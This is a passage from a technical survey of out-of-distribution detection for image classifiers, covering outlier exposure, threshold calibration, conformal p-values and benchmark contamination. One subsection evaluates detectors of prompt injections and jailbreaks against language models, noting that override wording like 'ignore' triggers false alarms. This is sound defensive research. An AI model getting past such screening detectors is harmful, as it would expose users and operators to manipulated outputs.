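| 50% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

OE was fairly robust, as the calculation for the ideal discriminator suggests, and TaylorOE mattered most when nearly all the "outliers" were ID pictures. But TaylorOE depends on the network being more confident about ID pictures than about outliers, so it will ignore a real outlier that the network confidently misclassifies, which is the kind a detector most needs to learn from.

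### Synthesized outliers

Developers who have no suitable outliers can generate them. SynOOD does this by editing images of known classes. Other methods generate only feature vectors, which is easier than generating realistic images.

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis; Du et al., 2022) fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and samples points from its unlikely outer regions. It then trains the network to give these points a different energy from real features. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) object that real anomalies may not follow such a simple distribution. The sampled points may also overlap with known inputs or fall in irrelevant regions.

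Their method, GCOS, looks for directions in which the features of a class hardly vary. It starts at the class mean $\mu$ and moves a distance $\alpha$ in such a direction $v$:

$$z = \mu + \alpha v$$

If $\alpha$ is too small, the point looks like an ordinary member of the class, and if $\alpha$ is too large, the network can recognize the point without learning anything useful. GCOS therefore computes the Mahalanobis distances of held-out ID images and places each synthetic point between the 95th and 99th percentiles of those distances. Suppose these percentiles are 16 and 25, and the features have a standard deviation of 0.5 along $v$. The distance of the synthetic point is $\alpha^2/0.25$, so $\alpha$ must lie between 2 and 2.5.

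GCOS then trains the network to separate the energy scores of real and synthetic features by a margin that adapts to each batch. Karzanov and Detyniecki report that GCOS outperformed earlier methods on near-OOD tests, the kind where outliers from OpenImages helped least.

Unlike real outliers, synthetic features are not computed from images, so they cannot be used to train the network's earlier layers on the appearance of unknown objects. If those layers discard the details that distinguish a viola from a violin, adding synthetic features cannot restore them.

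### Effects on accuracy and on unfamiliar outliers

Training with outliers can lower a classifier's accuracy on known classes. Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure (OE), using an outlier set from the OpenOOD benchmark. OE improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It lowered accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images of known classes (including blurred images, noisy images and images from other sources). Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell.

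The ideal solution would not have this loss of accuracy, because mixing the correct class probabilities with an even split keeps the most likely class in first place as long as $p$ is above zero. But a blurred picture of a dog may look more like the outliers than like the training pictures. If $p$ is 0.01 and there are ten classes, the ideal probability for "dog" is at most 0.109, against 0.099 for each of the others. A small error in the network can then change the predicted class.

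Other experiments found almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary test pictures. In the comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.16% without outliers and 95.06% with OE, and Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ to keep the effect negligible. Both results concern ordinary pictures, so they are compatible with the finding on covariate shift. They suggest that the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on the outliers and the training settings. Developers who use OE would need to measure accuracy on altered pictures as well as ordinary ones, especially if they expect new cameras or bad weather.

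Some alternatives interfere less with the class probabilities. In the ideal solution for the energy margin, these probabilities are the same as those of an ordinary classifier. The same is true of a network that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with a separate output that only estimates $p$, alongside the classifier. It reached an accuracy of 95.28% on CIFAR-10 and, with the score $p\,m$, an average FPR95 of 16.0%, close to OE's 15.2%. The energy margin was less accurate than its theory suggests, falling to 94.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 73.47% on CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test either network on covariate-shifted images.

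SCONE, which Bai and colleagues published in 2023, addresses the conflict more directly. It extends WOODS to wild data that contain altered pictures of known classes as well as new classes, and requires labeled ID pictures to keep a minimum energy margin. This is meant to put altered pictures of known classes on the same side of the boundary as ordinary ones.

Li and colleagues also tested an extra class for outliers, using a ResNet-18 with two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class of cups and skyscrapers. The model recognized bottles and cans as unknown but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers. They conclude that an extra class works only if the training outliers are very similar to the OOD inputs that arrive later, a condition they consider unrealistic for applications such as self-driving cars.

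However, two outlier classes are a severe test. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used the millions of varied pictures in OpenImages as outliers, their network with an extra class accepted only 2.4% of house numbers and no images of smooth noise. Variety can evidently make up for a lack of similarity when the OOD inputs look very different from the known classes. The same network accepted 72% of the unknown pictures on the harder task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, so Li and colleagues' objection still holds for near-OOD inputs.

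## Setting the threshold for use

Developers rarely know how common OOD inputs will be, so they usually set the threshold from ID data alone. They score a calibration set of ID inputs not used in training and take the 5th percentile of the scores as $\gamma$. With 999 calibration inputs, $\gamma$ is the 50th-lowest score. About 95% of later ID inputs should then pass.

This method keeps the rate of false alarms (rejected ID inputs) near 5%. It does not limit the rate of accepted OOD inputs, because the calculation uses no OOD inputs. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) note in *ASAT* that with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, detectors in the OpenOOD benchmark accept between 32% and 91% of OOD inputs at such thresholds. Bomatter and colleagues proved a limit on false alarms for their detector, SITN, but they point out that limiting the rate of accepted OOD inputs requires an assumption about how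 OOD data relate to ID data.

Developers who combine several scores also have to calibrate the combination. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) uses three detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and accepts an input only if all three accept it. The combination would reject about 14% of ID inputs if the detectors' false alarms were independent, and 15% if they never coincided.

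SITN avoids this problem by splitting the calibration set. One half converts each of its two statistics into a percentile, and the other half sets a threshold on the larger percentile. The proven limit is loose. With the 5,000 validation images for CIFAR-10, it is the intended rate plus about 15 percentage points at 95% confidence, but the measured rates were close to the intended ones.

### Conformal p-values

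A conformal p-value shows where a new score falls among the $n$ calibration scores:

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores} \le S(x)}{n+1}$$

The detector rejects an input $x$ if its p-value $p(x)$ is at most $\alpha$, the intended false-alarm rate. For example, if $x$ scores lower than all 999 calibration inputs, its p-value is 1/1000.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains why a threshold on the conformal p-value controls false alarms. Suppose the new input is ID and exchangeable with the $n$ calibration inputs, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely, as it is when they are drawn independently from one distribution. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$, and the p-value is that rank divided by $n+1$. With 999 calibration inputs, the p-value is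 at most 0.05 for exactly 50 of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the false alarm probability is 0.05. Ties can only raise the p-value, so they cannot make false alarms more frequent.

The argument holds for any network and any score, as long as developers fix the score before calibration. Even a useless score gives 5% false alarms, but it catches few OOD inputs.

Small calibration sets limit the choice of $\alpha$. With ten calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so a detector with $\alpha = 0.05$ never rejects anything. With 50 inputs, the possible p-values are multiples of 1/51, and the same $\alpha$ gives an actual false-alarm rate of 2/51, or 3.9%.

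A p-value of 0.03 means that roughly 3% of ID inputs score that low, not that the input has a 3% probability of being ID. Converting scores to p-values keeps their order, apart from ties, so it doesn't improve the ranking.

The 5% guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so the one set a developer has may give a higher rate. With 999 calibration inputs, the true false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points across calibration sets and exceeds 5% for nearly half of them. With 99 inputs, the standard deviation is 2.2 points.

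Bates and colleagues therefore construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. To set a single threshold, a developer with 999 calibration inputs who wants to be 95% sure of keeping the false-alarm rate below 5% has to use the 39th-lowest score instead of the 50th. The average false-alarm rate falls to 3.9%, and the detector catches fewer OOD inputs. The version by Bates and colleagues has to hold for all thresholds at once, so it misses somewhat more of them.

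### When OOD inputs are rare

Reviewers still see mostly ordinary inputs when the false-alarm rate is 5% instead of the 20% in the earlier example. Suppose again that 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector accepts 40% of those:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All inputs | 555 | 9,445 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 rejected inputs, about 11%, are truly OOD, and someone has to review all 555 to find them. The detector is still useful because it reduces the share of OOD inputs among those accepted from 1% to 0.4%.

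Catching more OOD inputs would not greatly raise the share of rejected inputs that are OOD. If the detector rejected all 100, the share would still be only 17%. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% while still catching 60 would raise it to 38%, but this requires a better score, because lowering the threshold alone would also make the detector accept more OOD inputs.

Developers can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of ID inputs among the rejected ones. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this rate on average when it uses conformal p-values. The procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and rejects the inputs with the $k$ lowest p-values.

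To reject 60 of the 10,000 inputs with a false discovery rate of 10%, the 60th smallest p-value must be at most $60 \times 0.1/10{,}000 = 0.0006$. A p-value that low requires at least 1,666 calibration inputs. The score must also place those OOD inputs below nearly all ID inputs. If it doesn't, the procedure rejects fewer inputs or none.

The p-values in a batch are not independent because they share one calibration set, and this causes some methods to fail. Fisher's combination test, for example, checks whether a batch contains any outliers. In a large batch with three times as many inputs as the calibration set, the test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

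A higher rejection rate may be worthwhile where reviewers have time to spare. *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic* (Meiri, Dubin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors for unknown kinds of internet traffic. Raising the rejection rate from 10% to 30% improved the true detection rate by up to 60%, while the false detection rate could rise by less than 10%. The best detector also changed with the rejection rate, so developers would need to choose a rate before choosing a score.

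### Thresholds that go stale

Exchangeability fails if familiar inputs change after calibration. Wang (2026) tested for this in *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data*, using data from ATLAS, a particle detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The task is to find minutes of data spoiled by faulty equipment rather than new classes, but the threshold is also a conformal quantile. Wang set it on earlier runs of the collider, aiming for 1% false alarms, and the rate on clean data from later runs was 1.0%.

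Measurements differ far more between runs than within one, so Wang scored each minute by comparing it with the rest of its own run. This gave clean data nearly the same score distribution in every run, which helped to keep the false-alarm rate steady. The rate of missed faults, however, varied with the training data. The detector caught 43% of artificial faults when its training included faults of the same types, but only 18% when it did not. Calibration could not reveal this drop because it used only clean data.

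Calibrating the threshold on training data is riskier because it can cause more false alarms (rejected ID inputs) than intended. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (July 2026) measured this effect in 96 settings with images, text and documents. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19.4% on average. The actual rate was 1.3 to 2.2 times the intended rate, depending on the type of network. Thresholds based on held-out test data gave 10.0%.

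Balachandran attributes the excess to drift in the spread of the features from the training data to the test data. But some of the settings used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, whose training and test pictures come from the same collection. In those settings, the more likely cause is that the network, or the scaling of its features, fits the training pictures too closely. A held-out calibration set would correct the resulting excess, but not the effect of a camera or hospital scanner introduced after calibration.

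### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors are designed to adapt to change by learning from the inputs they receive. One type stores inputs that looked OOD and gives lower scores to similar ones. It has no labels, so it stores a fixed share of each batch, choosing the inputs with the lowest scores.

Adding inputs judged OOD to the detector's memory goes wrong when OOD inputs are rare. If the detector adds 10% of all inputs but only 1% are OOD, at least 90% of its additions must be ID. These errors lead to more, because an ID input in the memory lowers the scores of similar ID inputs, making them more likely to be added.

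Balachandran describes the process with a simple model. If a share $u$ of the memory is wrongly ID, the expected share of errors among the next additions is $a + bu$. The memory stops changing when the two shares are equal:

$$u^* = a + bu^*, \qquad u^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

Here $a$ is the error rate with a clean memory, and $b$ measures the feedback. When half the inputs were OOD, $a$ was 0.02 and $b$ was 0.90, so feedback would raise the share of ID inputs in the memory from an initial 2% to about 20%. When only 1% were OOD, $a$ was 0.94 and $b$ was 0.03, which gives a share of 97%. In that case the memory fills with ID inputs almost immediately, and feedback adds little.

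The experimental results matched the model. When OOD inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the total, more than 90% of the inputs stored in the "OOD" memory ended up being ID. The AUROC fell by an average of 0.163 compared with the same detector without updates. A repeat with new random seeds gave a smaller drop, 0.114.

Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, compares each candidate only with a fixed reserve of known ID inputs, not with the memory, so earlier errors cannot make later ones more likely. In the main experiments, ID inputs made up at most 11.1% of the memory. WARDEN sets aside half of its false-alarm allowance for decisions based on the memory. Even with this cleaner memory, it detected a median of 11 percentage points fewer OOD inputs than the original score did with the full allowance, so developers using these features would do better without the memory.

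CDC, from the same study, updates only the threshold, using recent unlabeled inputs. Suppose at most 5% of these inputs are OOD and the limit on false alarms is 10%. If the detector rejects 9.5% of all inputs, it rejects at most $9.5/95 = 10\%$ of the ID inputs, even if every rejected input is ID. Developers can set the 5% bound as a matter of policy, or CDC can estimate it from p-values under an additional assumption.

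Balachandran tested CDC in 1,695 runs where the old threshold gave too many false alarms. CDC's false-alarm rate averaged 4.2%, below the 10% limit. In the median case, it caught about two-thirds as many OOD inputs as a threshold set with labeled data.

### Why unlabeled data are not enough

Some loss of detection is unavoidable without labels. Balachandran proves this with two hypothetical worlds that produce identical unlabeled data. In both, 5% of all inputs after deployment are additional ones whose scores follow the same distribution as the lowest-scoring 10% of ID inputs before deployment. These additional inputs are ID in one world, where familiar inputs have drifted, and OOD in the other. A method without labels receives the same data in both worlds, so it must choose its threshold in the same way.

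The tail now contains the additional 5% of inputs plus 10% of the remaining 95%, or 14.5% of all inputs. In the drift world, all of these are ID, so a detector limited to 10% false alarms can reject at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the tail. In the other world, the OOD inputs are spread through the tail in the same way as the ID inputs, so the same threshold catches at most 69% of them. Someone with labels could tell that the ID inputs had not changed and reject the whole tail, catching every OOD input with only 10% false alarms.

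If $\pi$ now stands for the share of OOD inputs, the highest share of them that such a method can be sure of catching is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.10$, this ceiling on the share of OOD inputs caught is 0.92 when 1% of inputs are OOD, 0.69 when 5% are, and 0.53 when 10% are. It applies to methods that guarantee the false-alarm rate under drift and describes the worst case, in which OOD inputs look exactly like the tail of the ID inputs. A detector can catch a larger share when OOD inputs score far below any ID input.

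### Updating the threshold with human labels

ASAT, the method by Yamada and colleagues, collects human labels during use. A person labels every input that the detector rejects and a random sample of those it accepts, 20% in the main experiments. Without this sample, nobody would discover the OOD inputs that the detector accepts.

The labels can be used to estimate the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. Suppose reviewers find 90 OOD inputs among the rejected inputs and 2 in the random sample of accepted ones. Each of the 2 represents 5 accepted inputs, so the detector accepted an estimated 10 of 100 OOD inputs, or 10%. Yamada and colleagues call an accepted OOD input a false positive, the opposite of Balachandran's usage.

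ASAT then chooses the lowest threshold at which this estimate, plus a margin for uncertainty, is at most 5%. This limits the error that the usual calibration method does not control. At first there are too few labeled OOD inputs to meet the limit, so the detector rejects everything and people handle every case. As labels accumulate, the margin shrinks and the detector accepts more ID inputs.

ASAT also updates the score, which comes from a small network trained on the classifier's features to separate the labeled OOD inputs from ID data. ASAT retrains this network after every 100 new OOD inputs at first and less often later, and adopts the new version only if it accepts clearly more ID inputs than the current one.

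In tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 20% OOD inputs, ASAT kept the share of accepted OOD inputs below 5% while the type of OOD input stayed the same. When it started from the energy score, it eventually accepted a share of ID inputs more than 40% higher than a method that updates only the threshold. When the OOD inputs changed from far-OOD to near-OOD partway through, the share of accepted OOD inputs temporarily exceeded 5%. It stayed within the limit when the change was from near-OOD to far-OOD.

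Yamada and colleagues prove that the limit holds with high probability for a more cautious version, provided the OOD distribution stays fixed. That version estimates the error only from inputs that arrived after the current score was trained. The proof does not cover the results of the tested version, because that version reuses older labels and has a margin with tuned constants.

The method would be slow if OOD inputs were rare. Even if none were accepted, a developer would need 59 labeled OOD inputs to be 95% confident that the acceptance rate at one fixed threshold is below 5%. Collecting that many would take about 300 inputs if 20% were OOD, and about 5,900 if 1% were. ASAT's margin requires more labels because it has to hold for many thresholds and at all times.

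### Detectors of unsafe prompts

Developers of language-model applications face the same calibration problem when they screen prompts. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model disregard its instructions, and a jailbreak is a prompt meant to get an answer the model should refuse. Developers train many detectors on examples of both kinds of attack and of harmless prompts, so these are not OOD detectors in the label-based sense. But developers still have to choose a threshold before new kinds of prompts arrive. A false alarm here is a harmless prompt that the detector blocks.

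Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested several detectors on three collections of prompts from outside the training sources. They compared the detectors by macro-F1, which measures accuracy at one threshold with equal weight on attacks and harmless prompts, and by the share of attacks caught at 5% false alarms. In each collection, the detector with the best macro-F1 was not the best at 5%:

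| Test prompts | Best macro-F1 | Attacks caught | Better at 5% false alarms | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa | 52.2% | RoBERTa with hand-written rules | 58.8% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | Word frequencies | 54.5% | DeBERTa | 60.0% |
| Standard injections | Sentence embeddings with rules | 23.6% | RoBERTa with rules | 30.5% |

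DeBERTa and RoBERTa are pretrained language models. DeBERTa's lead in the middle row is uncertain because its result had a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points across three versions of the training data.

At a 5% false alarm rate, LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, caught more of the standard injections than the detectors that Akinrele and Gowda compared it with. It did far worse on the prompts with suspicious wording, catching 0.3% of attacks at the same rate, probably because harmless prompts that contain words like "ignore" score as high as real attacks.

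These figures may be optimistic, because Akinrele and Gowda read them off the ROC curve for each test collection, whereas a deployed detector needs a threshold fixed in advance. Their validation set contained only 41 harmless prompts, so the lowest conformal p-value it could produce is 1/42, or 2.4%. With so few prompts, they could not set a threshold that guarantees a 1% false-alarm rate, even for familiar prompts.

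A high AUROC doesn't ensure good detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, trained detectors on the internal activations of six language models, using only safe data. On the Ministral model, their method, FreqMask-KM, had the best AUROC, 0.914, and caught 67.5% of unsafe cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. The one-class SVM, an older method, had an AUROC of only 0.829 but caught 69.4%. On LLaMA3, the one-class SVM had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.841, but caught only 18.5%.

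Thresholds for prompts must also allow for harmless changes of topic or source. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) accounts for this when calibrating a detector that monitors a stream of prompts for jailbreaks from a new source. It sets one limit on alarms for streams from a single known source and another for streams that switch between known sources, then picks the lowest alarm threshold that meets both. The calibration uses no data from the new source.

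A detector trained only on safe data has particular trouble with new kinds of harmless prompts because these, like unsafe prompts, are unfamiliar to it. When Chen and colleagues added two new harmless domains to the test data, the AUROC of FreqMask-KM ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. But the activations of new harmless prompts and unsafe prompts fell into different groups, so adjusting the scores separately in each group could distinguish them. Fitting this adjustment with labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. The labeled examples came from the same domains and kinds of attack as the test data, so another new domain would probably require its own labels.

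## Held-out OOD test sets

A detector's measured error rate depends on which OOD inputs the test contains and whether the detector's developers have already used similar ones. If they tune a detector on images of airplanes and then test it on airplanes, the result is weak evidence of how well it detects mountains. Researchers therefore set aside some OOD data and use it only to measure performance.

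### Four kinds of data

Building and testing a detector can take four kinds of data:

- ID training data teach the classifier its $K$ classes.
- Auxiliary outliers are for methods that train on OOD examples, such as Outlier Exposure (OE). Post-hoc detectors don't need them.
- OOD validation data help developers choose settings, such as the cap in ReAct or the size of ODIN's change to the input.
- OOD test sets measure the finished detector.

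Developers also set aside some ID pictures for tuning and testing.

The auxiliary outliers, the validation data and the test sets should have no classes in common. Using different pictures of the same classes is not enough. Suppose the outliers include pictures of bottles and the test set contains other pictures of bottles. The network can then learn to reject bottles just as it learns to recognize cats. A high AUROC would show that it can recognize bottles, but not that it can detect classes missing from its training data.

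Overlap between validation and test classes is a milder problem than overlap between training outliers and test classes. If both the validation and test sets contain bottles, for example, the developers choose the settings that work best on bottles, much as ODIN's developers did when they tuned it separately for each OOD dataset. If the training outliers and validation data share classes, the detector does well on the validation images because training covered those classes, and the developers may pick settings that suit only them.

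*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used benchmark, compared 35 methods from several neighboring fields in one software package, but some classes in its outlier training data also appeared in its test sets. Zhang and colleagues, who built the next version, wrote that this had "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". The overlap should have favored methods that train on outliers, yet the 2022 paper concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary or needed further study, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the scores.

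### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

Version 1.5, first posted in June 2023, keeps the classes of the three kinds of OOD data apart. Its two best-known benchmarks divide the data as follows:

| Role | CIFAR-10 benchmark | ImageNet-1K benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ID training | 50,000 pictures | about 1.2 million pictures |
| ID validation | 1,000 pictures | 5,000 pictures |
| ID test | 9,000 pictures | 45,000 pictures |
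| Auxiliary outliers | TIN-597 | none |
| OOD validation | 1,000 pictures from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet | 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O |
| Near-OOD test | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO |
| Far-OOD test | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

For CIFAR-10, the benchmark leaves out 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365, a collection of scenes, because they show CIFAR classes. To make the outlier set, TIN-597, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They used WordNet to find the 203 classes related to those of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and removed them, which left 597. They provide no outliers for ImageNet-1K because they found it hard to collect any that did not overlap with the test sets.

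TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet have separate classes, but they are not independent because both come from ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, OE raised the near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3%, but the far-OOD AUROC only from 77.8% to 81.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the large near-OOD gain to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. The validation images for ImageNet-1K come from the same collection as the OpenImage-O test set, so tuning may help more on OpenImage-O than on the other test sets.

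Wang, Vaze and Han measured how far each OOD test image lay from its nearest auxiliary outliers in feature space, and found that OE worked less well as this distance grew. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 300,000 random images as outliers, OE raised the average AUROC on six OOD datasets from 93.4% to 98.6%. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, this advantage mostly disappeared. On SSB-hard, the AUROC was 75.1% without outliers, 75.6% with pictures of places as outliers, and 72.6% with a large general collection of photographs. Similarity between the outliers and the test images seems to explain much of OE's success on the small benchmarks, but it is not always necessary, since Hendrycks and colleagues had found that natural images could help a classifier detect emojis.

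Zhang and colleagues also excluded the popular resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, because resizing left visible artifacts that a detector can pick up regardless of what the picture shows. These are two of the three datasets on which ODIN had appeared to do well. They left out ImageNet-O, another popular test set, because its creators had selected pictures on which a ResNet-50 was confident, which biases the comparison against the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

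### Near-OOD and far-OOD groups

For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues sorted datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD groups by content. Near-OOD images show specific objects, as CIFAR images do, while far-OOD images show digits, patterns or scenes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are also similar in style because both come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

OOD inputs with content closer to the ID data are not always harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the MSP did better on the near-OOD group (AUROC 80.3%) than on the far-OOD group (77.8%).

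ImageNet-1K has so many different classes that Zhang and colleagues could not say which datasets were closest to it in meaning. They instead grouped the datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. Any gap between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet-1K is therefore partly due to this grouping. The 2022 version of the benchmark put iNaturalist in the near-OOD group, which explains why papers still disagree about where it belongs.

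### Known objects in the test sets

In their 2023 paper on ImageNet-1K test sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked whether the pictures in common OOD datasets were really OOD. They inspected 400 random pictures from each dataset, looking for objects from any of the 1,000 known classes. The table gives some of their results.

| OOD dataset | Pictures with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
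| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With 400 pictures, the sampling error is at most about five percentage points, which is far too small to change the overall result. Yang, Wang and colleagues had used Species and ImageNet-O in the first version of OpenOOD and described both as carefully curated to remove known classes.

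Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In categorical contamination, the OOD class itself overlaps with a known class. Places contains the class "hayfield", and "hay" is an ImageNet-1K class. Fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly coincide with the known class "mushroom". SSB-hard consists of ImageNet-21K classes selected by their WordNet distance from the known classes. It includes "rainbow lorikeet", although "lorikeet" is a known class.

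Incidental contamination occurs when a picture from a valid OOD class also shows an object from a known class. A picture of the sky may contain an airplane, and a picture of a table knife often includes a plate. Many pictures in the "striped" class of Textures show zebras. Comparing class names does not reveal these cases.

Both kinds of contamination can make a better classifier look worse. For example, the vision transformer correctly answers "orange" for the photograph of a flying fox and oranges, but a test based on the main object counts that answer as an error.

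A short calculation shows how this can reverse a ranking. Let $c$ be the share of the test set that contains known objects, $a$ the share of those pictures that a detector accepts, and $f$ the share of the truly OOD pictures that it accepts. The measured false-positive rate, with ID as the positive class, is

$$\text{measured FPR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose a fraction $c = 0.57$ of the pictures in an OOD test set contain known objects, as in Species. A strong detector that accepts 90% of these pictures and 20% of the truly OOD ones has a measured FPR of 60%. A weak detector that accepts 50% and 40% has a lower measured FPR, 46%, although it is worse at both accepting known objects and rejecting OOD inputs.

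When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from their sample of Species, the FPR of a vision transformer fell by 25.6% with the MSP and by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis score. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the pictures counted as errors on Species contained known objects.

OpenOOD v1.5 dropped Species but still uses SSB-hard, which makes up half of its near-OOD average for ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues knew of the NINCO paper, which they describe as concurrent work, and included its new dataset beside SSB-hard. Suppose a perfect detector gives the contaminated pictures in SSB-hard the same range of scores as ordinary ID pictures. It would rank an ID picture above a truly OOD one every time, but above a contaminated one only half the time. Its AUROC on SSB-hard would be

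$$0.584 \times 1 + 0.416 \times 0.5 \approx 0.79$$

Even with 100% on NINCO, the detector's near-OOD average would be about 90%. A detector can exceed this figure only by scoring known objects in the OOD set lower than those in the ID set, for instance because the objects in the OOD set are small or partly hidden.

### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult test set without looking at every picture. An automatic filter that could replace this check would already solve the problem the test set is meant to pose. They therefore built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which contains 5,879 pictures in 64 classes.

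They began with candidate classes from existing datasets and websites. For each class, they consulted WordNet definitions, Wikipedia and, for species, the iNaturalist taxonomy to decide whether it overlapped with a known class. Then they inspected each picture themselves instead of hiring outside labelers. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely classes beside the picture. They discarded unclear cases and any picture in which a known object was even partly visible. They also removed pictures that did not show the OOD class, such as photographs of an animal's tracks.

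The displayed predictions could have introduced a small bias. A checker is more likely to notice a known object if the transformer predicted it, so any remaining contamination probably consists of objects that the transformer missed. This bias seems minor compared with the contamination in the older datasets.

In Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests on NINCO, the best detector, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, usually classifying them as sea lions. That mistake is understandable, but the same detector also accepted 84% of the donuts, most often as bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, most often as burritos. A different classifier, which had "fur seal" among its classes, identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so the pictures contain enough information to tell the two animals apart.

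### ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to have new classes without a change in style. They took all 31,807 pictures from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K. After filtering the classes with WordNet, they looked at 50 random pictures from each candidate class and found problems that the class names had not revealed. For example, nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a known class.

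ImageNet-OOD's creators spent six hours removing pictures that might have the wrong label. One person would have had less than a second for each picture, so some known objects probably remain in the background. NINCO is likely to be cleaner, while ImageNet-OOD is larger and closer in style to the ID data.

The two datasets also differ in content. At least 37 of NINCO's 64 classes are species, whereas ImageNet-OOD excludes living things, so a detector could do well on one dataset and badly on the other.

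Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table compares the average AUROC of six of these scores on ImageNet-OOD and on OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source than ImageNet's.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH-B, a version of ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
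| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% |

On OpenImage-O, three of the newer scores beat the MSP by three to six points. On ImageNet-OOD, the best of all nine scores was less than one point ahead of it. Much of the newer scores' advantage on OpenImage-O may come from differences in how the pictures were collected. But the two datasets contain different classes, which could account for part of the change.

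The maximum logit has a small lead over the MSP on ImageNet-OOD because it gives higher scores to ID pictures that the classifier mislabeled. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found this by splitting the ID pictures by whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. The maximum logit did not give new classes lower scores than the MSP did. Higher scores for mislabeled pictures help separate known from new classes, but they make it harder to reject wrong predictions, and the MSP did better at that, with 86.9% against 84.1%.

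They also ran the detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the detectors should do no better than chance, and on ImageNet-OOD the AUROCs were close to 50%. But the detectors somewhat consistently ranked blurred ImageNet pictures as OOD and noisy ones as ID. Differences in blur or noise can therefore affect a result even with an untrained network, which is a reason to match the style of ID and OOD test pictures.

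### How detectors rank

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that no detector was best on all of their benchmarks. Yahiaoui and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026, using the same protocol. Their own score, which is based on feature ranges, is listed in the table as BBAS. The version shown averages the scores for all classes, weighted by the predicted class probabilities. The results for the other detectors come mostly from the OpenOOD leaderboard. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC.

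| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 76.0% / 85.2% | 76.8% / 86.3% |
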